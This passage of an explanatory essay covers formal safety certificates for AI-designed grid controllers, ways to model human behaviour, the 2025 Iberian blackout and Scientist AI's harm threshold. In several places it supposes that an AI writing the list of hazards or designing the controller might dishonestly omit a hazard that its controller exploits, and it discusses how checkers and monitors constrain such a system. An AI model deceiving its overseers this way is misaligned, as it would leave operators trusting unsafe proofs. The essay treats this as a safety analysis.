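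Engineers now choose which models the proof must cover. The first two hold 99 per cent of the probability, and the engineers widen them into a continuous set that allows any stored energy from 120 to 150 GW·s and any loss up to 1.8 GW. A cut-off based on probability alone would be a mistake, because the least likely model is also the most dangerous. Engineers therefore need to look at what each discarded model would do, as well as how likely it is. Here they leave the old relays out of the main proof, because covering them would take at least 2.4 GW of batteries, and assign that case to a backup. (The discarded 1 per cent still has to enter the final estimate of risk.)

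They should also freeze the set before any AI starts designing the controller. An AI that could influence both the set and the controller might leave out a hazard that its controller would exploit.

### The controller and its certificate

An AI that nobody has to trust now proposes a rule: the batteries supply 3 GW for every hertz by which the frequency has fallen. If *x* is the fall in hertz, the model becomes

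d*x*/d*t* = (50 / 2*E*) × (1.8 − 3*x*)

The fall stops when the batteries replace all the lost power, which happens at *x* = 0.6, or 49.4 Hz.

To prove that the grid settles there, the AI supplies a Lyapunov function, a formula that gives each state of the system a score. The score is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and it always decreases as the system moves. For a marble in a bowl with friction, the score is its total energy, which falls until the marble lies still at the bottom. The score makes it possible to prove where the system ends up without calculating its path.

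For the batteries, *V* = (*x* − 0.6)² is enough. Substituting the equation above gives d*V*/d*t* = −(150/*E*) × *V*, which is negative for every positive *E*. The same function therefore works for every stored energy in the set, and *E* affects only how quickly the grid settles. The frequency also cannot fall below 49.4 Hz, because it would first have to reach 49.4 Hz, where it stops changing. By the same argument, the frequency falls less before settling when the loss is smaller.

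A small checker then repeats the algebra. It confirms that the coefficient is negative across the whole set, that the fall of 0.6 Hz is less than the permitted 0.8 Hz, and that 1.8 GW is within the batteries' capacity. If the AI had proposed 2 GW per hertz, the fall would have reached 0.9 Hz and the checker would have rejected the design.

### Handing over to a backup

Ammann says the end product for such systems could be a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour. In the example, the monitor compares the measured frequency with what the set of models allows. Half a second after the failure, no model in the set allows a fall of more than 0.16 Hz. If the old relays have disconnected the small generators, the fall is already 0.21 Hz, so no model in the set still describes the grid.

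The backup then disconnects 0.6 GW of factory load, as the owners agreed in advance. If it does so within two seconds of the alarm, the frequency falls no lower than about 49.37 Hz. Without the backup, the batteries would reach their limit about three seconds after the failure, and the frequency would fall to 48.8 Hz after about nine seconds.

The certificate has to cover the handover as well as the two controllers. Engineers must prove that the monitor raises the alarm soon enough and that the backup works from every state in which it might take over. The backup's guarantee holds only for its own set of models, which here includes losses up to 2.4 GW. Real measurements would make the monitor harder to set, since the frequency differs slightly from place to place in the first moments after a failure, and a monitor set too tightly would disconnect factories for no reason.

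### When nobody can write the certificate by hand

The example has one state variable, while a model of a national grid may have thousands. Ammann concedes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". She instead proposes using neural certificates, which involves training a second network to act as the Lyapunov function. When the checker finds a state where the score doesn't decrease, the next round of training uses that counterexample.

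The idea depends on checking being much easier than searching, which is less certain for neural networks than for the algebra above. Training uses a finite number of states, but the score has to decrease at every state, including those between the ones used in training.

One remedy is to check that the score falls fast enough at every point on a fine mesh. If mathematicians can prove a limit on how much the rate of fall changes over a short distance, a fast enough fall at one point means the score also falls at every state nearby. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) uses this method on railway power networks that were too large for general-purpose solvers. But a uniform mesh with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points for two variables and 100 million for four.

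Solvers that work with whole intervals of states avoid the gaps, but they have trouble close to the resting point. The score and its rate of change both approach zero there, so conservative bounds on them always include zero and the solver cannot confirm that the score is decreasing. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) therefore uses a separate local argument for a small ball around that point.

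A third method divides the states into regions where the network is linear and checks each region exactly. *Hyperlyve* (2026) does this and lists the regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools. It also proves that verifying this type of neural Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, which means that a single counterexample is easy to confirm, but no known method can quickly rule out all counterexamples in the worst case.

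So checking a neural certificate can take little computation in practice, depending on the network and the system. The checker may also no longer be small. A solver can address this by logging its reasoning for a much simpler program to replay, and Ammann's list of acceptable certificates includes such logs. They let people trust the result without trusting the solver, although someone still has to run the heavy computation once.

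### Certificates for random disturbances

Wind gusts and changes in demand may briefly raise the score even when the controller is good. For such systems, researchers use reach-avoid supermartingales, which *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) introduced and tested on three standard learning problems. A reach-avoid task is to reach a target region without entering an unsafe one. A supermartingale is a quantity that does not increase on average, like a gambler's money in a casino.

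The score starts at 1 or less and is at least λ, a number greater than 1, everywhere in the unsafe region. It must fall on average at every step until the system reaches its target. A gambler who starts with £1, never borrows and plays only games that lose money on average has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever holding £1,000. By the same reasoning, the system has at most a 1/λ chance of entering the unsafe region before it reaches the target. For a grid, the target could be a frequency close to 50 Hz and the unsafe region anything below 49.2 Hz.

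Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) tightened this limit in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*. If each step can change the score only a little, the system needs at least *N* steps to reach the unsafe region. The score shrinks on average by a factor γ at each step, so the chance of failure is at most γ*ᴺ*/λ. In their example, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 100, the guaranteed chance of success rises from 99 per cent to about 99.87 per cent.

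### How large the experiments have been

Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on an agent that crosses a square of nine rooms while random noise disturbs every step. The only two state variables are the agent's coordinates, and the method requires the equations of motion in advance. When a single network was trained for the whole crossing, the agent sometimes hit a wall, and the method could not certify the network. They then divided the journey into shorter tasks and allowed up to four hours for each. The guaranteed probability of success ranged from 57.7 to 75.1 per cent for individual tasks. It was 33.0 per cent for the whole journey, because the probabilities along the path multiply.

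These are lower limits, and the agent probably does much better, since none of the certified paths the researchers plotted touched a wall. But no grid operator could use a 33 per cent guarantee. The experiment is more useful as early evidence that dividing a task can make a proof possible where a single attempt fails.

A grid can be divided into regions, and assume-guarantee reasoning could let engineers certify each region separately. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), funded by ARIA, works out the mathematics. Each component has a Lyapunov function that may rise, but only by an amount that depends on the disturbance from its neighbours. To join components, engineers have to show that each one's guarantee is at least as strong as the next one's assumption, with enough slack to absorb the effects of connecting them.

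To see why the slack matters, suppose each of two regions has a proof that its frequency deviates by at most 0.3 Hz plus half the other's deviation. Then neither can deviate by more than 0.6 Hz, since 0.3 plus half of 0.6 is 0.6. If each region instead passed on 1.1 times its neighbour's deviation, both bounds could hold without limiting either deviation. The paper contains no experiment, so there is no system size to report, and Capucci and Myers leave practical implementation to later work.

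In newer work directly on power systems, *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to make wind turbines support the frequency of a small grid that also has diesel generators. A conventional program first calculates near-optimal responses to many sampled disturbances, and the network learns to imitate them. A training constraint ensures that a Lyapunov function exists for a model with four state variables: the generator's speed, its mechanical power, its fuel valve and the turbine's speed. The rate-of-change formula comes from the first equation of that model.

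The certificate covers less than the title suggests because the Lyapunov condition leaves out the disturbance. It shows that the model returns to rest after a disturbance has passed, but not that the frequency stays within its limits on the way. Those limits enter through the examples that the network imitates. Kamal and colleagues tested the controller in a detailed simulation of a 33-node grid and found that the frequency stayed "close to" the limits when several machines were running. The certificate does not automatically carry over to this larger simulation. Capucci and Myers prove that a certificate for a simple model also holds for a detailed one if the simple model tracks the detailed one exactly, but a four-variable model of a grid is only an approximation.

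In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certified the largest reported system, a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. Their other test systems included power-system models. They used monotonicity, which means that raising any variable or input never lowers any variable later on. If higher states are also more dangerous, checking the highest corner of a block of states is enough to clear the whole block. Under mild assumptions, the number of simulator runs then grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

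Ordinary frequency control lacks this property because the governor closes the fuel valve when the frequency rises, so an increase in one variable lowers another. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be rewritten as a larger monotone one, and that engineers can sometimes design a controller to make a system monotone, but the rewriting often loosens the resulting limits. The figure of 13,659 is therefore good evidence that certificates can scale when a system has a helpful structure, but weak evidence about a national grid with governors.

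Other recent papers make narrower claims. *Neural-Analytica Energy Functions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026) combines formulas with neural networks and leaves more detailed models of the grid's dynamics to future work. *Expanding the Transient Stability Region of Attraction of Networked Grid-Interactive Inverters* (2026) comes closest to a small version of the pairing. It proves that a group of inverters will recover from any state inside a certified region, then uses a statistical model fitted to simulations to estimate how much further the safe region extends. An operator could rely on the proof inside the certified region and treat the area beyond it as a well-supported estimate, provided that nobody later merges the two.

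### What the checker cannot catch

Suppose the batteries in the worked example respond three seconds late because of slow communications, and no model on the list includes a delay. The certificate still passes, because its algebra is correct for the equation it describes. On the real grid, the batteries would keep adding power after the frequency had recovered and keep withdrawing it after the frequency had fallen again. With 150 GW·s of stored energy, these swings would slowly die out. With 120 GW·s they would grow, because the rule can then tolerate a delay of at most about 2.5 seconds.

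Honesty matters most at the first step of the pairing, when an AI writes the list of models. If that AI leaves out the delay or the old relays, every later step can work perfectly and the grid can still fail, because a checker will pass a valid proof about an incomplete model. Ammann makes a similar point when she says that trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. If the list is good, an AI that designs the controller can be dishonest without doing much harm, provided that its actions are limited to charging and discharging batteries, because the checker catches a false proof whoever wrote it.

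### Does a bounded domain need Scientist AI?

Much of the first step does not need AI. Engineers have long used system identification, which means fitting the unknown quantities in a model to measurements. They can estimate *E* from the frequency traces of earlier failures, or add up the stored energy of the running machines. If the only uncertainty were whether *E* is 120 or 150 GW·s, a Predictor would add very little.

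System identification is weaker when the structure of the model is wrong. If no large failure has occurred since the owners were told to change their relays, the frequency traces contain no sign of the old settings. The evidence is in inspection reports, invoices and letters, and somebody has to read them and judge how reliable they are. LawZero's contextualization step suits this kind of evidence, and the Predictor can give a probability for a cause that doesn't show up in the measurements.

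A general frontier model can also read inspection reports and suggest hazards, and ARIA cancelled its machine-learning work because it expected such models to acquire the needed skills anyway. That expectation is probably right for designing controllers and finding certificates. Dalrymple told ARIA that a trusted proof checker gives an AI feedback that is hard to cheat, because a proof has to cover every case, not only those in a test. AI companies can therefore use the checker to train better provers.

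No such checker exists for the list of hazards. A proof checker can reward a model for proving that the batteries will hold the frequency, but not for mentioning that they may respond late. Models may also get better at listing hazards through ordinary training, as they learn more engineering, but the argument from automatic feedback does not apply. ARIA's forecast is also about what models will be able to do, and a model that can list a hazard may still leave it out. Ammann writes that the benefit from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and she lists as an open question whether the programme should assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

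LawZero's design is meant to remove the incentive to leave things out, since nothing in the Predictor's training rewards an answer for its effects. That is an advantage if the design works, but an honest Predictor can still overlook a hazard that is missing from the records. It can also get the probability wrong in either direction. If it gave the old relays 0.01 per cent, the engineers might not bother with a backup, and if it gave them 30 per cent, the operator might buy 0.4 GW of batteries it didn't need. A long list of hazards is useful only if the probabilities are reasonably calibrated, because every model engineers add to the set makes the controller more expensive or the proof harder to find.

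Operators can also look for gaps in the list by asking several AI systems from different developers to propose hazards independently, having their own engineers review the results, and testing the batteries' response time before relying on it. They can also ask an AI directly for the probability that the frequency will fall below 49.2 Hz after a failure with the main controller running alone. If the listed models are complete and their probabilities are right, the answer should be about 1 per cent. An answer of 5 per cent would suggest that the AI was giving weight to causes missing from the list. A frontier model could answer the same question, but the comparison is informative only if the probabilities it gives are calibrated, which is what LawZero is trying to achieve.

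Scientist AI therefore looks useful but not essential for a controller like this one. The domain is bounded partly because engineers can measure most of what matters, and measuring protects against a bad model better than trusting whoever proposed it. The case for Scientist AI is strongest for rare failures that depend on equipment the operator does not own and cannot easily inspect, such as the relays.

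Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving conventional engineers, a frontier model and a prototype Predictor the British records from before August 2019, and asking each to list ways a single lightning strike might cause a loss of more than 1 GW, with probabilities. The blackout is probably already in a frontier model's training data, so a fair test would need incidents that operators have not yet published. Nobody seems to have run such a comparison, so ARIA's expectation that ordinary models will be good enough and LawZero's case for a different kind of training are both largely untested on the part of the job where the difference would matter.

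## How to represent people inside an engineered system

The old relays in the grid example are still in service because their owners have not replaced them. Most systems that look bounded also depend on people's decisions. Consumers decide when to use electricity, operators switch equipment by hand, drivers brake for reasons no sensor records, and attackers look for anything the engineers overlooked. No known equation describes how these people behave, but a proof needs some mathematical statement about what they may do.

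Adding household batteries to the grid example shows how much depends on that statement. Suppose 120,000 households each have a battery that sells 5 kW to the grid when the price is high, for a total of 0.6 GW. They all use the same app, which stops the sales as soon as the price drops. One evening the price drops in the same second that the 1.8 GW power station fails. The grid loses 2.4 GW, as much as in the case with the old relays, and if *E* is only 120 GW·s, the frequency again starts to fall at 0.50 Hz per second. The main proof covers losses only up to 1.8 GW, so it does not apply.

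In formal verification, assumptions about people normally go in the specification of the system's environment. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that engineers often prove that a system has some property when it runs in a specified environment, and that writing out the specification makes their assumptions explicit. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia and colleagues (2016) list modelling the environment among five main challenges for verifying AI. They doubt that anyone could even name all the relevant variables for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. Researchers had tried modelling people either as non-deterministic, meaning any action on a list may happen, or as stochastic, meaning each action has a probability. Seshia and colleagues wanted guarantees about how accurate such models are.

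Engineers have at least four ways to represent people in a model. The table applies each to the household batteries, using invented figures.

| Representation | What engineers assume about the batteries | What they can then claim | How the claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case set | They may drop anything up to 0.6 GW at any moment | The frequency stays within limits whatever the owners do | Someone acts outside the set, or covering the set costs too much |
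| Behavioural contract | The app spreads every change over ten minutes | The frequency stays within limits if the app's maker complies | The maker breaks the contract, or the contract allows something harmful |
| Statistical region | The drop is within 80 MW of the forecast on at least 90 per cent of evenings | The frequency stays within limits on at least that share of evenings | Owners change their behaviour after the measurements |
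| Learned model of choice | A neural network predicts what the owners will do | Each outcome has an estimated probability | Owners face a situation unlike the training data |

### Worst-case sets

A worst-case set gives the strongest guarantee, and it works best where something physical limits what people can do. Engineers still have to find the right limit. If a household battery selling 5 kilowatts stops, the balance changes by 5 kilowatts, but if it switches to charging at 5 kilowatts, the balance changes by 10. The limit for all the batteries is therefore 1.2 GW, twice the figure in the table. An app that buys electricity when it is cheap might cause such a swing unintentionally, and an attacker who controlled the app could cause it on purpose just after a power station had failed.

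The grid would then be 3.0 GW short. The operator's own batteries can supply 2 GW and the backup can disconnect 0.6 GW of factory load, so the frequency would keep falling. To include this case in the main proof, the operator would need 50% more batteries, and the controller would have to respond with 3.75 GW per hertz instead of 3. Its corrections would then start to make things worse at a communication delay of about 2 seconds, instead of 2.5.

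A worst-case set usually represents attackers better than a probability does, because attackers can choose the worst moment and records of ordinary evenings are little help in predicting when they will strike. Engineers can often make the set smaller by changing the system. For example, if no app may control more than 20,000 batteries, a break-in at one app can change the balance by at most 0.2 GW.

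Worst-case sets work less well on roads, where drivers could physically do far more than they normally do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a motorway with other cars on every side. The car can do nothing to guarantee that the others won't hit it, and the only way to rule out the situation is to stay off the road.

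### Contracts and the safe-distance rule

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye therefore aimed instead to prove that a self-driving car never causes an accident, provided that other road users stay within reasonable limits. They based their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, on the legal duty of care, which expects drivers to allow for other people's ordinary mistakes but not for everything that could happen.

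Their simplest rule covers a car following another on a single lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the contract allows. The rear car takes some time to respond, and may even be accelerating during that time. It then brakes at some guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. If both cars start at speed *v*, the smallest safe gap is

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / (2*b*) − *v*² / (2*B*)

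Here *t* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b* is its minimum braking and *B* is the front car's maximum braking. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), *t* is 1 second, *a* is 3 metres per second squared, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8. The rear car covers 31.5 metres before it brakes and 136.1 metres while braking. The front car covers 56.3 metres before it stops, so the gap has to be 111.4 metres.

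The proof that this gap is enough relies on the front car braking harder than the rear one. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap can only shrink until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula covers both cases. The result extends to a whole journey by induction. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond as described until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, so each dangerous period ends without a collision. A car can also apply the rule to every other vehicle separately and obey the strictest result, which keeps the calculation manageable in traffic.

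The safe gap depends on *B*, the assumed maximum braking of the car in front. If that car brakes at 10 metres per second squared, the gap needs to be 122.6 metres, and a rear car that followed its rule by staying 111.4 metres behind would still hit it at about 34 km/h. Raising *B* makes the assumption safer but requires more cautious driving. At the extreme, the rear car has to allow for the one ahead stopping instantly and stay 167.6 metres behind it, which few motorways have room for. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, since they determine what every driver may assume about the others.

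This is assume-guarantee reasoning applied to people. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the approach as less about how to drive safely than about breaking safety down into conditions that someone can check. Its main advantage over a general claim about human nature is that these conditions can be checked. An inspector can measure how hard a car brakes, and a crash investigator can establish who broke which rule. But the theorem is partly about blame, and a proof that the self-driving car was not at fault does not meet a safety specification under which nobody may be hurt.

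Mobileye had a commercial interest in such a rule, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a good reason for not relying on test mileage instead. They want the risk of a fatal accident to be at most one in a billion per hour of driving, which would take about 30 billion miles to show. Any change to the driving software would restart the count, because other drivers respond to what the car does. A simulator may likewise predict accidents well for one version and badly for the next, if the new version occasionally confuses people in a way that the simulator doesn't model.

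### Statistical regions, and what happens when people react

Conformal prediction turns past forecast errors into a region that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Suppose a grid operator has forecast the drop in household battery power on 99 evenings. It ranks the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, say 80 MW. The next evening's drop then has at least a 90 per cent chance of being within 80 MW of the forecast, because the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors, and so has a 90 in 100 chance of being no larger than the one the operator chose.

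This argument needs no theory of why people sell electricity, and it works with any forecaster, though a bad one produces a wide region. It requires exchangeability, which means that the 100 evenings were equally likely to occur in any order. The stated coverage is also an average, so a region with 90 per cent coverage could be right on nearly every mild evening and wrong on most freezing ones, when the grid has the least spare capacity. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most one in a thousand takes at least 999 evenings of data, or nearly three years.

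Exchangeability fails when people respond to how engineers use the region. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, tested this with simulated vehicles that had to cross a circle without colliding. Each vehicle forecast where the others would go and kept a margin around the forecast. The researchers first set the margins from 1,000 recorded runs in which the vehicles kept no margins. Once the vehicles kept margins, they drove differently, so the recordings no longer described their behaviour.

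With three vehicles and a target of at most 10 per cent misses, the true position was outside the region 40.4 per cent of the time. Collisions happened in only 2.3 per cent of runs, so a miss does not always lead to an accident. When Binny and Dixit spread the same amount of data over four rounds and recalibrated after each one, misses fell to 11.0 per cent. When they also retrained the forecaster, misses fell to 7.1 per cent and there were no collisions. With two vehicles, a single calibration missed only 0.3 per cent of positions when 15 per cent was acceptable, and the vehicles were so cautious that some runs ended in deadlock.

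The researchers also prove that repeated recalibration settles if the vehicles respond weakly enough: a change in the margin must alter their behaviour too little to cause an equally large further change in the margin. In the experiment, however, the regions from recalibration alone started to drift again when the researchers ran more rounds.

Another drawback of recalibration is that the region may be wrong until the process settles. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, tried to keep every round safe. In their simulation, a pedestrian moves away from an approaching car, but the forecaster assumes that she walks straight on. The target coverage was 90 per cent, but coverage fell to nearly zero when the region was calibrated only once. Recalibrating after each round also gave almost no coverage at first,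 but coverage later recovered.

Their remedy is to widen the region before the car changes its plan. The extra width is the size of the change multiplied by an upper limit on how strongly the pedestrian can react. With this added, coverage stayed at the target throughout the simulation. But the limit is a worst-case assumption about a person, and the researchers had written the simulated pedestrian's reactions themselves. In a second study with drones, no method failed, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour. Neither team's experiments involved real people, so they show how coverage can fail but not how often it would fail on a street.

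Some reactions are too strong for any such method. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses a number *L* for how far a change in the predictor can shift the distribution of outcomes. It studies the equilibrium, where retraining no longer changes the predictor. If *L* is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the stated coverage and a region that rules anything out at that equilibrium, however much data it uses.

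The proof uses two hypothetical populations. In one, an event always happens slightly more often than predicted, and in the other slightly less often. One round of data hardly distinguishes them, but with repeated retraining the predicted probability rises towards one in the first population and falls towards zero in the second. A region that excludes either outcome can therefore be badly wrong. The result concerns the worst environment with a given *L*, so a particular group of people who react strongly may still be predictable.

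When *L* is below 1, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *L*)². Compared with *L* = 0, that is 4 times as much data when *L* is 0.5 and 100 times as much when it is 0.9. If the factor of 100 applied to the 99 evenings, the operator would need 27 years of records. The guarantee also covers only the equilibrium, but a grid has to keep working on the evenings before it reaches equilibrium.

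People can also change for reasons unrelated to the system. For a car among pedestrians, *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) gives the examples of traffic density, visibility and social norms. It uses a generative model to anticipate such changes and allows for errors in that model, but it too tests the method in a simulator. For the household batteries, a statistical region therefore seems suitable for deciding how much reserve to buy on an ordinary day. It is a poor basis for the main safety proof unless something else limits how strongly the owners can respond.

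### Learned models of human choice

The best-known attempt to train a general model of human choice is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants, in tasks such as choosing between gambles or learning which of several options pays best. Given a description of an experiment and what a participant has done so far, Centaur predicts the participant's next choice.

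Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did in almost every experiment. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure. These are strong results for a single model, so an operator might reasonably hope that a similar model could predict how many households would override their app during a cold spell.

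Much of the criticism of Centaur concerns whether it explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism for human thought and could be fitted to data that did not come from people, which makes it a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's answers cannot show that a system works as they do, because a system that does not think can produce the same answers as one that does. It says Centaur's proponents take for granted that similar behaviour is enough to show this.

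A grid responds only to what people do, so an engineer may not care whether Centaur thinks. But the reasons for people's behavior become important when a new controller or price rule puts them in a situation that nobody has recorded. For example, a theory that owners ignore small price changes because they rarely open the app implies that they would respond more if the app sent alerts. A model that has only matched past choices may also predict this correctly, but its past accuracy is weaker evidence that it will. The experiments in Psych-101 also have fairly low stakes, and they differ greatly from the situation of a household worried about its heating, and even more from that of an attacker.

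Engineers could put a learned model such as Centaur inside a proof, since a trained network is a fixed mathematical function. If a verifier could handle a network of that size, it might prove that the controller keeps the frequency within limits for every household Centaur can simulate. To extend that result, engineers would still need a limit on how much real households differ from the simulated ones, and only one of the other three representations could supply it.

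Scientist AI would have a similar role, but its theories are meant to be explicit, which could be an advantage. Engineers could read a theory about the owners, look for evidence against it and use it to widen a worst-case set. Nobody appears to have tested a Predictor on human choices.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Just after 12:33 that day, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. UKERC, a British energy research centre, reports in *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) that the blackout affected nearly 60 million people and that full restoration took about 17 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by two chairs from operators that the blackout had not affected. In March 2026 the panel published its final report, which ENTSO-E summarises in *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The panel found many interacting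 causes and did not try to assign blame.

Reactive power is energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid during every cycle without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it. If a generator that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises, which can make other generators disconnect to prevent damage.

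The collapse was fast. At 12:32:00 the voltage was below 420 kilovolts on a grid with a nominal voltage of 400, according to Modern Power Systems. The briefing on ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the later steps. At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 MW near Granada. At 12:33:16 it lost 727 MW near Badajoz, and a second later another 928 MW across five provinces. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

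A physical model can describe this chain well if voltage is one of its variables. The controller in the worked example would have failed here because its only variable is frequency. UKERC quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia, the stored energy *E* in that example, would not have kept the peninsula synchronised with Europe. Automatic equipment in both countries disconnected customers, as the example's backup does, but that defence deals with falling frequency and could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Disconnecting customers can even raise the voltage further, because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded.

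The operators' actions, rather than physics, partly explain why so little was holding the voltage down. Earlier that day, the Spanish and French operators had followed an agreed procedure to calm oscillating power flows. The procedure worked, but it also raised the voltage. Spanish operators had disconnected shunt reactors while the oscillations were pushing the voltage down, and they had to reconnect them by hand. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to add the rest. A model should therefore make the simple and realistic worst-case assumption that operators do nothing during the twenty seconds that mattered most.

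Some plant owners had not kept to their side of the contract. The panel found that many protection settings did not match the requirements or the grid's needs. Power Magazine reports that some plants disconnected at voltages below the limits in the rules, and that some did so instantly, leaving no time for a brief spike to pass. Some conventional power stations also failed to provide reactive power as required. Any proof that assumed the plants complied would have been invalid that day.

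The rules were inadequate even when plant owners obeyed them. Spain allowed the voltage to reach 435 kilovolts, and some plants only had to stay connected up to that level, which left no margin between a permitted voltage and a mass disconnection. Portugal's limit was 420 kilovolts. Many wind and solar plants operated with a fixed ratio of reactive to ordinary power, so they did not respond to the voltage and absorbed less reactive power whenever they cut their output. Conventional plants had to follow their reactive-power target at least 75 per cent of the time, but the rules set no response time and no financial penalty for missing the target.

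The European scale for classifying incidents had a gap, because it counts high voltage only after 30 seconds. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), which reproduces part of the panel's report, notes that the voltage in Spain was above 110 per cent of nominal for 16 seconds. A monitor that used the same 30-second threshold would have raised no alarm before the grid collapsed.

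The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said in its own report that events had gone far beyond the N-1 criterion, the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any single component. The company has an interest in that conclusion. UKERC calls the conditions challenging but says they should not have been "unexpected or unmanageable", which seems the better reading. N-1 is a worst-case set that treats failures as separate events, but in Spain one rise in voltage could disconnect many plants at once. The event fell outside the set, which is evidence that the set was too small but little evidence about whether anyone could have foreseen the event.

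For a grid like this, the most natural way to represent plant owners is as a contract, because laws and connection agreements already contain one. But the contract has many parties. If a proof needs 50 plants to have the right settings, and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is about 36 per cent. Engineers should therefore prove that the grid survives some number of breaches, including simultaneous breaches by plants that may share a mistake because the same contractor set them up.

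A statistical region would have been little help in estimating that number, because Europe had never had a blackout of this kind. A Predictor could try to estimate it, as with the old relays, but the evidence may not be good enough, since even the panel could not determine why some plants had disconnected. According to pv magazine, this was because of gaps in the data, and two manufacturers of solar inverters had supplied theirs voluntarily. Engineers can read a plant's protection settings when they visit, so the Predictor might be most useful for ranking plants by how likely their settings are to be wrong, to show engineers which to visit first.

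## What a probability can settle about open-world questions

The answer to an open-world question may depend on causes nobody has listed, including how people respond, so inspecting equipment cannot settle it. Because no certificate covers such a question, a combined system would have to rely on the Predictor's probability. Anyone who receives that probability needs a rule for acting on it and some reason to believe it.

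### One piece of advice, from draft to decision

Suppose the grid operator expects to run short of power during a very cold week. An AI system drafts a message asking the half a million people in one region to switch off their electric heating between five and eight in the evening. Most would put on a jumper, but someone might bring a charcoal barbecue indoors and die of carbon monoxide poisoning. The operator has Scientist AI check the message before it goes out. The message and its numbers are invented, but the steps of the check come from the design that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026. Their formulas cover releasing the Predictor's own answers, and the researchers intend the guardrail to judge other actions in a similar way.

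The designers first describe the harm in plain language, for example "at least one person in the region dies of carbon monoxide poisoning this week". The surrounding software collects the context, which here is the text of the message, the weather forecast and perhaps a record of earlier messages. The Predictor then estimates the probability of the harm twice, once assuming the operator publishes the message and once assuming it does not.

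The Predictor has to treat publication as an intervention by the operator, not as evidence about the state of the world. Suppose the message has no effect, and the chance of a death is 20 per cent in cold weeks and 5 per cent in mild ones. The operator publishes only in cold weeks. A system that had only learned how deaths correlate with messages would give 20 per cent with the message and 5 per cent without it, wrongly implying that the message raises the risk.

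As in the toxin example, the software withholds the message if the change in the log-odds of harm reaches the threshold:

change = ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀))

Here *p*₁ is the estimate with publication and *p*₀ the estimate without it. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular threshold, so the value of 1 used here is only illustrative. With this threshold, the odds of harm can grow by a factor of up to about 2.72. If the Predictor estimates a 10 per cent chance of a death without the message and a 20 per cent chance with it, the log-odds rise by 0.81, which is below the threshold, so the message goes out.

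### What the threshold lets through

The threshold may seem strange because it allows a message that doubles the chance of a death but stops much smaller increases in risk. Suppose the designers also ask about a fire that kills a hundred people, and the Predictor estimates its chance at 1 in a million without the message and 3 in a million with it. The change is 1.10, so the software withholds the message. If the poisoning kills one person, publication adds 0.1 expected deaths from poisoning and 0.0002 from fire. The rule therefore blocks the message because of the fire, which adds 500 times fewer expected deaths than the poisoning.

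With a threshold of 1, the largest increase that the rule allows depends heavily on the starting risk:

| Chance of harm if withheld | Highest chance allowed if released | Extra harms in a million such decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 1.7 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 16,700 |
| 10% | 23.2% | 132,000 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 231,000 |

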